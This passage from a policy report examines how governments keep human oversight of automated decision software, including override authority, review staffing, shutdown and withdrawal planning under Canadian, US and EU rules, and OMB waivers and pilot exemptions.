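### What an official needs in order to overrule a system

An examiner who suspects that a score of 84 is wrong needs the authority to depart from it and enough time to read the file. She also needs information about how the software reached the score, and evidence to check it against. The program must let her record a different result, and she must be confident that overruling the software won't count against her.

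Organisations often wrongly assume that operators have authority and that their override works, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an example from the report in which advisers had the authority to overrule a system, but workload, training and pressure stopped them from doing so.

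Officials reviewing a decision need evidence from outside the software. In the benefits office, the examiner found the namesake's wages by opening the payslips. If she had seen only the score and the wage figure behind it, the two would have looked consistent. The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

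Even small penalties for overruling a system can discourage officials from doing it. Accepting a score might take one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. An examiner who rejects a score and pays a fraudulent claim may have to explain herself, but if she accepts a score that turns out to be wrong, she can blame the software. A cautious examiner will therefore accept the score in doubtful cases. For this reason, the EDPS wants operators to be able to act "without fear of repercussions", as the law firm Fox Rothschild puts it in its summary, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data-protection agency (AEPD), includes independence and capacity among the qualities to examine, along with authority, competence and diligence.

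The binding rules secure some of these conditions better than others:

| Rule | Authority | Time | Information | Control in the software | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, Levels III and IV (2023 text) | Yes | Not stated | Documentation and training | Yes | Not stated |
| M-25-21, high-impact AI | Implied | Not stated | Training | Unspecified; fail-safe when practicable | Not stated |
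| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Not stated, but overseers must have "necessary support" | Yes | Yes, including a stop control | Not stated |
| Australian Migration Act, section 495B | Yes, in the applicant's favour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these rules gives officials time to overrule decisions or protects them from penalties for doing so. Time and protection depend mainly on budgets, performance targets and supervisors' attitudes, which are hard for central government to regulate. A central office can easily check whether a program has an override button, but it would have to spend some weeks in a benefits office to learn whether officials are afraid to use it.

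### Whether officials use the power

The best-known criticism of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight.

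Green also objects that such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by saying that a human always has the last word, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case. This is a good argument against relying on an override alone, but a weaker one against having an override, because an agency can justify a tool beforehand and still need a way to correct mistakes later.

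Poland's experience supports Green's pessimism. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. The explanations included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The clerks had the authority to change the profile and software that let them do it, but lacked the other conditions.

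A study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Workers there use a tool that gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared workers' decisions on reports displayed with correct and incorrect scores.

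The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault occurred during actual use, not in an experiment, so the workers' decisions affected real families. However, the study covers only one county, and the workers still followed some of the wrong scores.

The contrast with Poland probably has a lot to do with the information each worker had. A hotline worker has heard the caller's account and can look up the family's history, so a score that doesn't fit them stands out. A Polish clerk had mostly the same answers that the computer had used. The clerk could have asked more questions, but that would have made the next person wait.

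More recent experiments suggest that people may also fail to override discriminatory advice. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

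This result is compatible with the Allegheny study. A wrong score for one family may conflict with something the worker knows about that family, but discrimination often shows up only across many cases. If a system rejects 30% of women and 20% of men with similar qualifications, a reviewer who looks at one rejected woman may find nothing unusual in her file. Overrides are therefore better at catching isolated mistakes than systematic unfairness, which an agency needs to look for by comparing results across groups.

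In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment for some defendants, chosen at random, and was free to ignore it. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), found that the assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This supports leaving the decision with a human, but the result may not apply to a benefits examiner, who doesn't have a hearing and lawyers on both sides as a judge does. The trial also suggests that an agency shouldn't assume a tool helps just because an official can disregard it.

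### What a low override rate can show

Figures like the Polish one look damning, but an override rate is hard to interpret on its own. As an illustration, suppose officials overrule the software in 50 of 10,000 cases, or 0.5%, and are right every time. Very different offices could report that figure:

| | Wrong outputs | Errors officials correct | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive officials | 50 | 50 | 0 |
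| Faulty software, inattentive officials | 800 | 50 | 750 |

A manager who sees only the 50 overrides can't tell these offices apart. That requires an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. The office could draw 400 cases at random and have experienced examiners decide them without seeing the software's output. The examiners should disagree with the software in about 32 cases if it is wrong 8% of the time, and in about 2 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. With a sample of 400, 32 disagreements would be compatible with a true error rate of about 5% to 11%, which isn't very precise but is enough to distinguish the two offices.

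Examiners also disagree with one another, so some of those 32 cases might be judgment calls. The office can allow for this by having two examiners review some of the same files independently and measuring how often they differ.

An agency could also test its officials. A manager might slip 40 made-up files with wrong scores into the normal queue and count how many the officials correct. If they correct 30, the override is working reasonably well, and a low override rate on real files suggests that the software makes few mistakes. If they correct only 3, a low rate is little evidence of that. Because the files are invented, the errors that officials miss in them don't harm real claimants.

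A count of overrides becomes useful when combined with an estimate of the software's errors. If the software makes 800 errors and officials overrule it 50 times, they have corrected at most 50 errors, or about 6%. Appeals can provide similar evidence. If officials never overrule the software in a year and a tribunal reverses 300 of the resulting decisions, officials are missing errors that the tribunal can find.

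A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Officials who overrule 40% of outputs may have a bad tool, or they may be replacing sound recommendations with their own prejudices. Setting a target for overrides would therefore be a mistake, because officials under pressure to reach 5% could do so by overruling correct outputs.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends keeping logs of decisions and tracking both how often people override a system and how well they detect errors. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires testing and periodic human review of high-impact AI where feasible, but it doesn't specifically require agencies to count overrides. An agency could therefore comply with the memo without knowing whether its officials have ever overruled the tool.

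### The cost in staff time

Careful review takes a lot of labour. Suppose an office has officials check the software's output in 10,000 cases a month. At 20 minutes per case, the checks take about 3,333 hours a month, which requires about 22 officials working 150 hours each, while at 2 minutes per case they take about 333 hours and require about 2 officials.

In two minutes, an examiner may be able to read the score and the draft letter, but probably can't open the payslips and compare them with the wage record. An office that went from 25 examiners to 3 after buying the software has in effect chosen the two-minute check, even if its written procedure still calls for a full review. Most of the savings that justified the purchase may have come from the 22 salaries the office no longer pays.

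Some officials argue that government lacks the resources to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part before the software's work has any effect. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the idea "untenable" at a conference in Washington in October 2026. He said that after cutbacks the department lacked the staff and contract support for it: "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

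Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, on networks the agency had analysed and was continuously monitoring, and under a good risk-management framework. He also called for more regulation of AI.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of humans in the loop. He stressed the threat that AI poses to security and compared deploying it to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". His point about accountability doesn't address Rojas's point about money, because an agency can be fully responsible for a system's mistakes and still not have 22 people to look for them.

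Both men work in information technology, and the discussion was about AI agents and network security. Rojas's substitutes for a human work better there than in benefit claims. Minimal privileges can stop an agent from deleting a database it shouldn't touch, but they don't help a claimant whom a scoring tool wrongly refuses, because the tool is allowed to refuse claims or recommend that an examiner refuse them. And if the tool reports back at the end of the month, the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

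However, both settings have the same shortage of staff, and an agency that ignores it will probably end up with two-minute checks. It would do better to concentrate its reviews where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the software in the illustration proposes to refuse 900 of the 10,000 claims and approve the rest. Two officials with 300 hours a month between them could spend 20 minutes on each proposed refusal, while the software approves the other claims by itself. Canada's immigration department does something similar with some visitor visa applications. Its software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse an application.

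Under this arrangement, nobody sees the claims that the software wrongly approves, and fraudsters may learn what gets past it. The office would therefore also need to check a random sample of approvals. A third official who spent all 150 hours a month on this, at 20 minutes per claim, could check 450 approvals, or about 5% of them.

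## Planning a shutdown while keeping the service running

An office that relies on software for most of its decisions can stop using it only if someone has worked out how to manage without it. Canada's Directive treated this as preparation for breakdowns. The US memos and the EU AI Act require agencies to stop using certain systems but leave them to work out most of the practical arrangements.

### Canada's contingency requirement

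In the 2021 edition of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to establish "contingency systems and/or processes". Departments had to have contingency plans or backup systems in case a Level III or IV automated decision system was unavailable, but this requirement did not apply to systems at Levels I and II.

These thresholds are based on how the decisions affect people, which is a poor guide to how hard the service would be to run by hand. A Level II system might process 50,000 small refunds a week, far more than any staff could handle, and need no plan. A Level III system that handles ten cases a week would need one, though an officer could probably decide them in a day or two.

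The third review, by Bitar and colleagues, criticised the wording because neither the Directive nor the government's security policies defined "contingency". The report gave the views of the Secretariat's policy team, not of the government. The security policies already required much the same work under other names. Each department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, approves a three-year security plan that covers IT security and business continuity, and a chief security officer makes sure staff carry it out. A team that wrote its own contingency plan for a scoring tool might duplicate or contradict that plan.

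The 2023 amendments therefore renamed the requirement "IT and business continuity management" and tied it to the Directive on Security Management. At Levels III and IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now required departments to establish recovery strategies, business continuity plans and other relevant security controls "in coordination with designated officials". The review had proposed "and/or" in this list, but the adopted text has "and", so departments had to establish all of them.

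But the earlier wording required plans or backups to be *available*, while the 2023 wording required strategies and plans to be *established*. A department could meet the 2023 requirement with an untested document. Linking the duty to the security rules may make up for this, since security officials have more practice planning for disruption than benefits program managers do.

In its fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed removing the requirement, explaining in its slides that it wanted to avoid redundancy with the Policy on Government Security. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft left out both the clause and its row in the table of duties.

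It is less clear whether the Treasury Board kept the continuity requirement when it amended the Directive in June 2025. Mabkhout does not list continuity among the amended Directive's requirements that vary by impact level, but the Board may well have kept it, judging by the clause numbers she cites. In the 2023 text, two clauses, on continuity and security, stood between the clauses on staff training and legal advice. The draft kept only the security clause. Mabkhout cites the adopted clauses on training and legal compliance as 6.3.9 and 6.3.12, which again leaves room for two clauses between them.

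Without the clause, departments would still have to follow the general security rules. However, Bitar and colleagues describe those rules as protecting the continuity of critical services, and a system can have a high impact on individuals without supporting a service that a department would call critical. A tool that screens applicants for public service jobs might be an example. The department could suspend hiring for a month without endangering anyone, but an applicant might miss out on the job.

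### Using an outage plan for a withdrawal

Outage plans are written for systems that people intend to restore. Whether the Canadian requirement also covers deliberately withdrawing a system depends on what "unavailable" means. Bitar and colleagues interpret the word broadly, counting "decisions to suspend or modify an automation project" among the disruptions that a plan should cover, along with technical difficulties, natural disasters and cyberattacks. On that reading, a department with a Level III system should already know what it would do if it had to switch the system off.

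Some of the measures listed in the 2023 text suit this purpose better than others. A recovery strategy is designed to restore the same software as fast as possible, so in the benefits office with the faulty wage matching, a backup server would bring back the bad matches. The continuity plan is more useful because it sets out how examiners should decide claims on paper, but its author may have assumed that they would do so for only a few days.

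The length of a shutdown matters because an office can use measures for four days that it can't keep up for a year. It can postpone training, borrow people from another team, ask examiners to work on Saturday and delay less urgent claims. A lasting shutdown requires new staff, a different system or a simpler way of deciding claims, and a manager can't arrange any of these over a weekend.

An earlier version of the software can sometimes serve as a fallback. The 2023 Directive required suppliers of proprietary software to deliver all released versions to the department for safekeeping. If a March update introduced the fault, the department might return to the February version while the supplier repairs it. This works only if the department's licence and equipment allow it to run the old version and someone has checked that it does not have the fault.

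The impact questionnaire can show early whether a fallback is realistic. Bitar and colleagues proposed asking departments whether they had considered manual processes and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. One possible answer was that the service could not be delivered at all. A department that chooses this answer before launch can hardly expect its staff to take over if the system is withdrawn, and a peer reviewer could reasonably ask what it plans to do instead.

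Even if a manual process works at launch, staff can become less able to carry it out over time. In its January 2026 guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments not to treat AI as a way to replace staff, but it also expects higher-value work to replace some repetitive tasks over time. Examiners who have spent three years on complex appeals may no longer know the criteria for ordinary claims, and newer colleagues never learned them. An office could maintain this skill by having staff decide a small share of cases each month without the software, which would also provide an independent check on the software's accuracy.

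### An illustration of a four-week withdrawal

Suppose an office receives 8,000 cases a week and its system handles all of them. If the system is shut down, staff can decide only 1,500 a week, so the backlog grows by 6,500 cases a week and reaches 26,000 after four weeks.

When the system comes back, the office can handle 10,000 cases a week, 2,000 more than it receives. It needs 13 weeks to clear the backlog, so a four-week withdrawal disrupts the service for 17 weeks.

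| Weeks without the system | Backlog at restart | Further weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 26,000 | 13 |
| 12 | 78,000 | 39 |
| 26 | 169,000 | 84.5 |

The order in which the office takes cases greatly affects how long individual claimants wait. If it works strictly by date of arrival, nobody waits longer than about three and a quarter weeks, but people who apply after the restart also have to queue. If it decides new cases at once and uses only spare capacity for old ones, a person who applied on the last day of the withdrawal waits 13 weeks, while one who applied the next morning waits hardly at all. A manager judged on how fast the office decides new cases might choose the second method.

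The plan also has to specify which cases staff decide during the withdrawal. If 1,000 of the 8,000 weekly cases are urgent, for example because the claimant faces eviction, staff can decide all of these and 500 others. If the software used to identify the urgent cases, staff will need another way to do so.

No amount of careful ordering is enough for a permanent withdrawal, because the backlog would reach 338,000 after a year. If 30 examiners produce the 1,500 decisions, the office would need 160 to keep up with arrivals and would have to train the other 130 before they could contribute much.

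The office may be able to withdraw only part of the system. If the fault affected only the system's 1,200 weekly refusals, staff could decide those cases themselves while the system continued to approve the other 6,800, and no backlog would form. The office would need software that lets it switch off refusals without switching off approvals. A supplier can build in such a switch fairly cheaply at the design stage, but adding one during a crisis is much harder.

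### Clauses that order a stop

The Directive's 2023 text does not explicitly require a department to stop using a system that breaks the rules. Departments must monitor outcomes and check compliance on a schedule, and the Treasury Board can respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The November 2024 draft required departments to "take corrective actions" but did not specify which, so a department could withdraw a faulty system, retrain its staff or adjust a threshold.

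In the same review, the Secretariat proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI for a separate directive. Its examples included inferring people's ethnicity from their hair and eye colour, and taking police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a ban would in effect require a department to withdraw an affected system already in use, whatever safeguards it had added.

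Other rules order a stop more directly:

| Rule | Trigger | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (2024, since rescinded) | Minimum practices are missing after the deadline, or risks stay too high despite mitigation | Stop using the AI |
| M-25-21 (2025) | High-impact AI does not meet the minimum practices | Safely discontinue the use, and have a plan for doing so |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The user has reason to think that a high-risk system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and inform the supplier or distributor and the regulator |
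| New York's LOADinG Act, as first passed | An impact assessment finds discriminatory or biased outcomes | Stop using the system and the information it produced |

The main stopping clause in M-25-21 depends on whether the agency followed procedures. An agency that never carried out an impact assessment must discontinue even a tool that works well, unless it has a waiver. The clause is easy to apply because an auditor can see whether an assessment exists. Article 26 depends on danger, which is closer to what claimants care about but gives a reluctant manager more room to argue. It requires only a reason to think that the system may present a risk, not proof of harm.

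The Office of Management and Budget had combined the two approaches in M-24-10. An agency had to stop using a system if it lacked the minimum practices. If the practices were in place but the remaining risks were still unacceptable, the agency had to stop "as soon as is practicable", which allowed for cases where it couldn't stop at once. The word "safely" in M-25-21 has a similar effect. If a hospital's software warns nurses about patients who are getting worse, switching it off at midnight without extra staff on the ward could do more harm than leaving it on until morning. Agencies could also use this wording to excuse months of delay, so a shutdown plan is more credible if it includes a date.

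Article 26 also makes the body that uses a system partly responsible for its data. Input data that the user controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, according to SpringLex's copy of the article, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An authority that feeds old wage records into a sound model therefore has to correct the records, and can't simply suspend the system and wait for the supplier to repair it. The 2026 postponement covers these duties too, though the law firm Matheson advises organisations to continue preparing in *The AI Digital Omnibus*.

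The New York clause went furthest because it also covered information the system had already produced. In the benefits office, examiners would have had to stop requesting new scores and disregard the ones in their open files. But in 2025 the legislature narrowed the act considerably, mainly to a state inventory of AI and the disclosure of tools used in employment decisions. The original clause probably no longer binds agencies, but it is still a useful model for anyone drafting a withdrawal rule.

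### The steps of a withdrawal

The Office of Management and Budget asked US agencies to explain in their public compliance plans how they would terminate AI that doesn't comply. The people who have to shut it down need to know who does what, in what order, and what happens to claimants in the meantime, so a plan that only promised to stop using the AI would be of little help to them.

Someone first has to notice the fault and report it to a person who can act. The Directive's method is scheduled monitoring, but an annual check could miss a fault for eleven months. Examiners and appeal officers are likely to see the first signs, so a plan could include a contact for them to call and a threshold, such as ten similar errors in a week, at which a manager must investigate.

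Canada's 2023 text specifies who approves the launch of a system, but no clause specifies who may switch it off. The deputy head approves the launch at Level III and the Treasury Board at Level IV, and the 2024 draft would have added the assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. If people assumed that only the body that approved the launch could reverse it, a Level IV system might stay in use until the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, found time to meet. It would be better to let the senior manager of the service stop the system alone and reserve the higher approval for the restart, because some weeks of delay from a mistaken stop are less serious than the harm a mistaken restart could repeat.

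US agencies can use their existing security rules to shut a system down. A senior official must authorize a federal information system before it operates and can withdraw the authorization later. But this official usually focuses on intrusions and data leaks, and may never hear about unfair refusals unless the plan puts the official in contact with the Chief AI Officer.

Even after staff remove the score from examiners' screens, the software may still run every night on a schedule, send its results to a fraud team in another agency, or trigger letters through a separate mailing program. To shut all of this off, staff need a list of these connections, which they should draw up while the system is working normally. They also need to preserve the system's records. If a supplier deletes the account on the day the office closes it, the office may never find out which claimants the software scored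 wrongly.

Those who need to be told about the withdrawal include examiners, any other office that receives the scores, and claimants whose payments will be late. Article 26 adds the supplier or distributor and the regulator, which helps other users of the same product. If a hundred municipalities have bought the same scoring tool, a report from the first to find a fault can alert the others.

Pending cases are easy to overlook. When a system is withdrawn, hundreds of open files may already contain a score and a draft refusal, and an examiner who sees a score will find it hard to disregard. A careful office would remove the scores from these files, cancel the drafts and release any payments it held only because of a score.

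The largest gap concerns decisions the office has already made. The stopping clauses in the US memos and Article 26 apply to further use of the system, so an agency could comply with them and leave every earlier refusal in place. If the system in the illustration had been faulty for ten weeks before anyone noticed, it would have decided 80,000 cases. Staff who can decide 1,500 cases a week would need about 53 weeks to recheck them all, and could decide nothing else in that time. Rechecking only the 12,000 refusals would take eight weeks. Good records could shorten this further by helping staff find, for example, the refusals that relied on a wage match between people with the same name.

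Relying on appeals would cost less, but many claimants may have missed the deadline. If the agency can identify the affected decisions itself, it has little excuse for waiting for complaints.

Finally, the plan needs a test that the system must pass before it restarts. Under M-25-21, an agency may resume using a system it stopped for non-compliance once the system complies. Canadian departments must review the impact assessment on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. A department could argue that correcting a bad match changes neither, and might restart the system without a new assessment. A stricter plan would require the repaired system to decide a sample of old cases correctly, including those that exposed the fault, before it handled new cases. Someone other than the repair team should judge the results.

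### Contract terms for stopping or changing a system

When an agency has bought its software, many of these steps depend on the contract. In the United States, the right to end the contract is seldom the main difficulty, because standard clauses let the federal government do so for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government must pay for completed work and certain costs of ending early.

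An agency may have the right to end its contract for a scoring system but be unable to do so without stopping the office's other work, because the scoring may be part of a case-management product that also holds every claimant's file. The agency then needs a contract term that lets it switch off the scoring and keep the rest. It also needs the right to export its data in a format that other software can read, and some help from the supplier during the move.

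The Office of Management and Budget addressed this problem in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued the same day as M-25-21. It told agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier with contract terms on matters such as data portability and knowledge transfer. It also said agencies should have suppliers notify them before adding new AI features to a product. Without such notice, an agency could withdraw a scoring tool and then receive a similar one in a routine update.

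Canada's rules are strongest on inspection. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must retain the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside experts. Mabkhout confirms that these rights remain in the amended Directive. They help a department prove that a system is faulty, but don't give it the right to repair the system. For repairs, the department needs a licence to modify the software or a promise from the supplier to fix serious faults within a set time.

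Payment terms affect the decision too. A department that pays per case saves money during a withdrawal and can spend it on overtime. One that has paid for three years in advance gets nothing back unless the contract provides for a refund, and its managers may hesitate to leave an expensive system idle. They should ignore money they can't recover, but they may have to explain the purchase to auditors.

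In its 2026 guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns that dependence on suppliers can limit access to data and make changes harder. It suggests that departments with ageing infrastructure consider supplier-hosted software that needs little integration with their own systems. Such software is easier to disconnect because fewer programs rely on it. But the supplier usually decides when to update it and may run only the latest version. A department that wants to be able to return to an earlier version after a bad update has to secure that right before it signs the contract.

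## Deadlines, waivers and exemptions

An agency whose system falls short of the rules doesn't always have to switch it off. In both US memos, OMB gave agencies time to comply, let their Chief AI Officers waive particular safeguards, and exempted some systems. M-24-10 also allowed extensions, and nearly all the systems agencies first reported under it received one. Canada and the European Union rely less on waivers and more on long transitions for existing systems.

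### Extensions under the 2024 memo

In M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies until 1 December 2024, about eight months, to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. An agency that couldn't feasibly meet this date for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year, which could not be renewed. It had to apply before 15 October, explain why it couldn't comply in time, describe how it was limiting the risks, and present a plan for full compliance.

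OMB granted extensions for almost all rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, even though an outside office made the decision and the extra time had a fixed end, which make these terms look strict. The government-wide inventory of December 2024 contained 227 such uses (FedScoop, *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*), and 206 of them, or about 91%, received an extension (MeriTalk, *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*). That figure is hard to reconcile with *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), in which the federal chief information officer wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

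Most of the extensions went to Veterans Affairs. It had 145 of the 227 flagged uses and all the other agencies together had 82, so it must have received at least 124 of the 206 extensions. In Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), a spokesperson said that many of the department's AI uses are medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. Such a device has been tested in another way, so a missing minimum practice is less alarming than it would be for a new benefits tool, but the clearance doesn't show how well staff at a particular hospital use the device.

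An extended system could also have most of its safeguards already. According to Martorana, by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. At most 68 of the 227 uses then lacked an independent evaluation, so at least 138 of the extended ones had one. Yet MeriTalk lists independent evaluations among the practices for which agencies most often requested more time. Some agencies probably asked for time they turned out not to need. An agency that was unsure in early October had to apply then or risk having to shut down its system in December.

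The 91% applies only to the December count. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 351 flagged uses. If none of the later additions received an extension, the share with extensions would be about 59%.

### The new deadline of April 2026

When the Office of Management and Budget rescinded M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, the longest extensions still had eight months to run. The replacement memo, M-25-21, gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI followed the new minimum practices. It didn't mention the old extensions, which presumably lapsed with the requirement they had postponed. Every agency had the same new deadline, whether or not it had received an extension.

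An agency with a full one-year extension therefore gained four more months, even though OMB had ruled out renewals. If its benefits tool lacked an independent evaluation in December 2024, it could lawfully run the tool without one for a total of 16 months. The only advantage for agencies that had done the work on time was having less left to do. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024.

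M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions. An agency whose system didn't comply by April 2026 had to stop using it unless the agency obtained a waiver, ran the system as a pilot, or determined that it wasn't high-impact.

### Waivers under the current memo

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver, after consulting other relevant officials, and the officer can't delegate the decision. Each waiver lifts one or more minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer must assess the risks of that system in the setting where the agency uses it, and then find in writing that following the practice would do one of two things:

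- leave people's safety or rights at greater risk overall
- hinder the agency's critical operations to an unacceptable degree

The first ground covers cases where a safeguard would do more harm than good. Suppose an agency has a model that predicts where a wildfire will spread, and an independent review would take three months in the middle of the fire season. If the agency's existing forecasts are much worse than the model's, people could die because of the delay. The officer might waive the review but keep the other practices, such as testing and staff training.

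The second ground is easier to interpret broadly, because OMB didn't define "unacceptable" or "critical" and a manager can usually describe a service as critical. Cost alone isn't a ground, but an agency short of staff could argue that diverting examiners to test a fraud model would delay benefit payments. This argument would be stronger for a two-week delay in a disaster program than for a permanent shortage of testers, which the agency could fix by hiring.

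A waiver has no maximum length. The officer must certify each year that it is still valid and reassess it if the system or its use changes significantly, and may revoke it at any time. An agency could keep a waiver for ten years this way, whereas an extension under M-24-10 could last only one year. OMB decided on extensions itself, but it only receives a report on a waiver. M-24-10 also allowed waivers on the same two grounds, and in 2025 OMB kept them but dropped extensions.

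OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the officer to send OMB a form within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. M-25-21 requires the report to cover the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each active waiver on their websites by 3 April 2026. If an agency withholds a system from its public inventory, it must still publish how many such systems have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. These counts don't show what a system does or which requirements the agency waived.

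### The exemption for pilots

M-25-21 exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration". The Chief AI Officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead and keep a central record of the certification. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

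There is a good reason for this exemption, since an agency can't learn how a tool performs in a real office without using it in one. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but as a last stage of testing and with strong safeguards. Its exclusions covered only products an agency was evaluating before purchase, and work to bring a system into compliance, such as controlled tests. OMB barred agencies from applying the exclusions to AI in real-world conditions unless the memo specifically allowed it.

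OMB gave no figures for "limited". A benefits agency might try a fraud model on 12,000 claims in one region for six months. The trial would cover a small share of the national total but still affect 12,000 households, and the agency would be unlikely to let suspected fraudsters opt out. The memo doesn't limit how often an agency may extend a pilot. Canada's Directive would cover the same trial.

Pilots are less visible than waivers. Agencies must list pilots in their inventories, but OMB's reporting guidance requires them to answer questions about testing, fail-safes and appeals only for high-impact AI that is fully deployed. Agencies also do not have to send OMB a separate report when they certify a pilot.

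### Why waivers were rare

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 deadline and examined the inventories they had published. Most inventories didn't mention waivers. A few listed a waiver as a possible answer, but the agencies never chose it. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use.

That waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so there was no minimum practice to waive. But the department stated in the tool's entry that the Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. The question about independent review is multiple choice in OMB's template, so someone may have picked the wrong answer. Or the department may have thought the tool was high-impact at first and failed to update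 the whole entry. It didn't respond to FedScoop's questions.

Several inventories from April showed high-impact uses with unfinished safeguards and no sign of a waiver, so the small number of waivers doesn't seem to be mainly due to agencies having put all the safeguards in place. Agencies also had easier ways to avoid the requirements, including moving a use back to an earlier stage of development or reclassifying it.

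| Route under M-25-21 | Who decides | Test | Time limit | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate it | The practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | None, but yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
| Pilot | Chief AI Officer | Limited scale and duration | No figure | The public, through the inventory, unless the agency withholds the entry |
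| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The use doesn't meet the definition | None | OMB, on request; the public, through a summary |

A finding that a use isn't high-impact exempts it from every minimum practice, while a waiver removes only the practices it names. Under the 2024 memo, M-24-10, both required much the same work. Only the Chief AI Officer could make such a finding about a listed use, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 kept these conditions for waivers but relaxed them for findings, although a table at the end of the memo still has agencies report both to OMB every year. Agencies attributed some reclassifications to the phrase "a principal basis", but M-24-10 had also told them to consider whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision, so the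 lighter procedure may explain some of those changes.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the Department of Homeland Security of taking this route by arguing that a human reviews the AI's output. Under M-25-21, that argument alone isn't enough. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that has obtained the department's surveillance records.

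A waiver also carries some risk for the officer who signs it. If the system later harms someone, a public document will show that the officer accepted a missing safeguard. A finding that the system was never high-impact is less awkward, and another official can make it. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their methods, and thinks they could show how well agencies are managing risk. An increase might be a good sign if it meant that agencies were admitting to gaps they had previously avoided disclosing by classifying systems as not high-impact.

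### Homeland Security's power to waive any requirement

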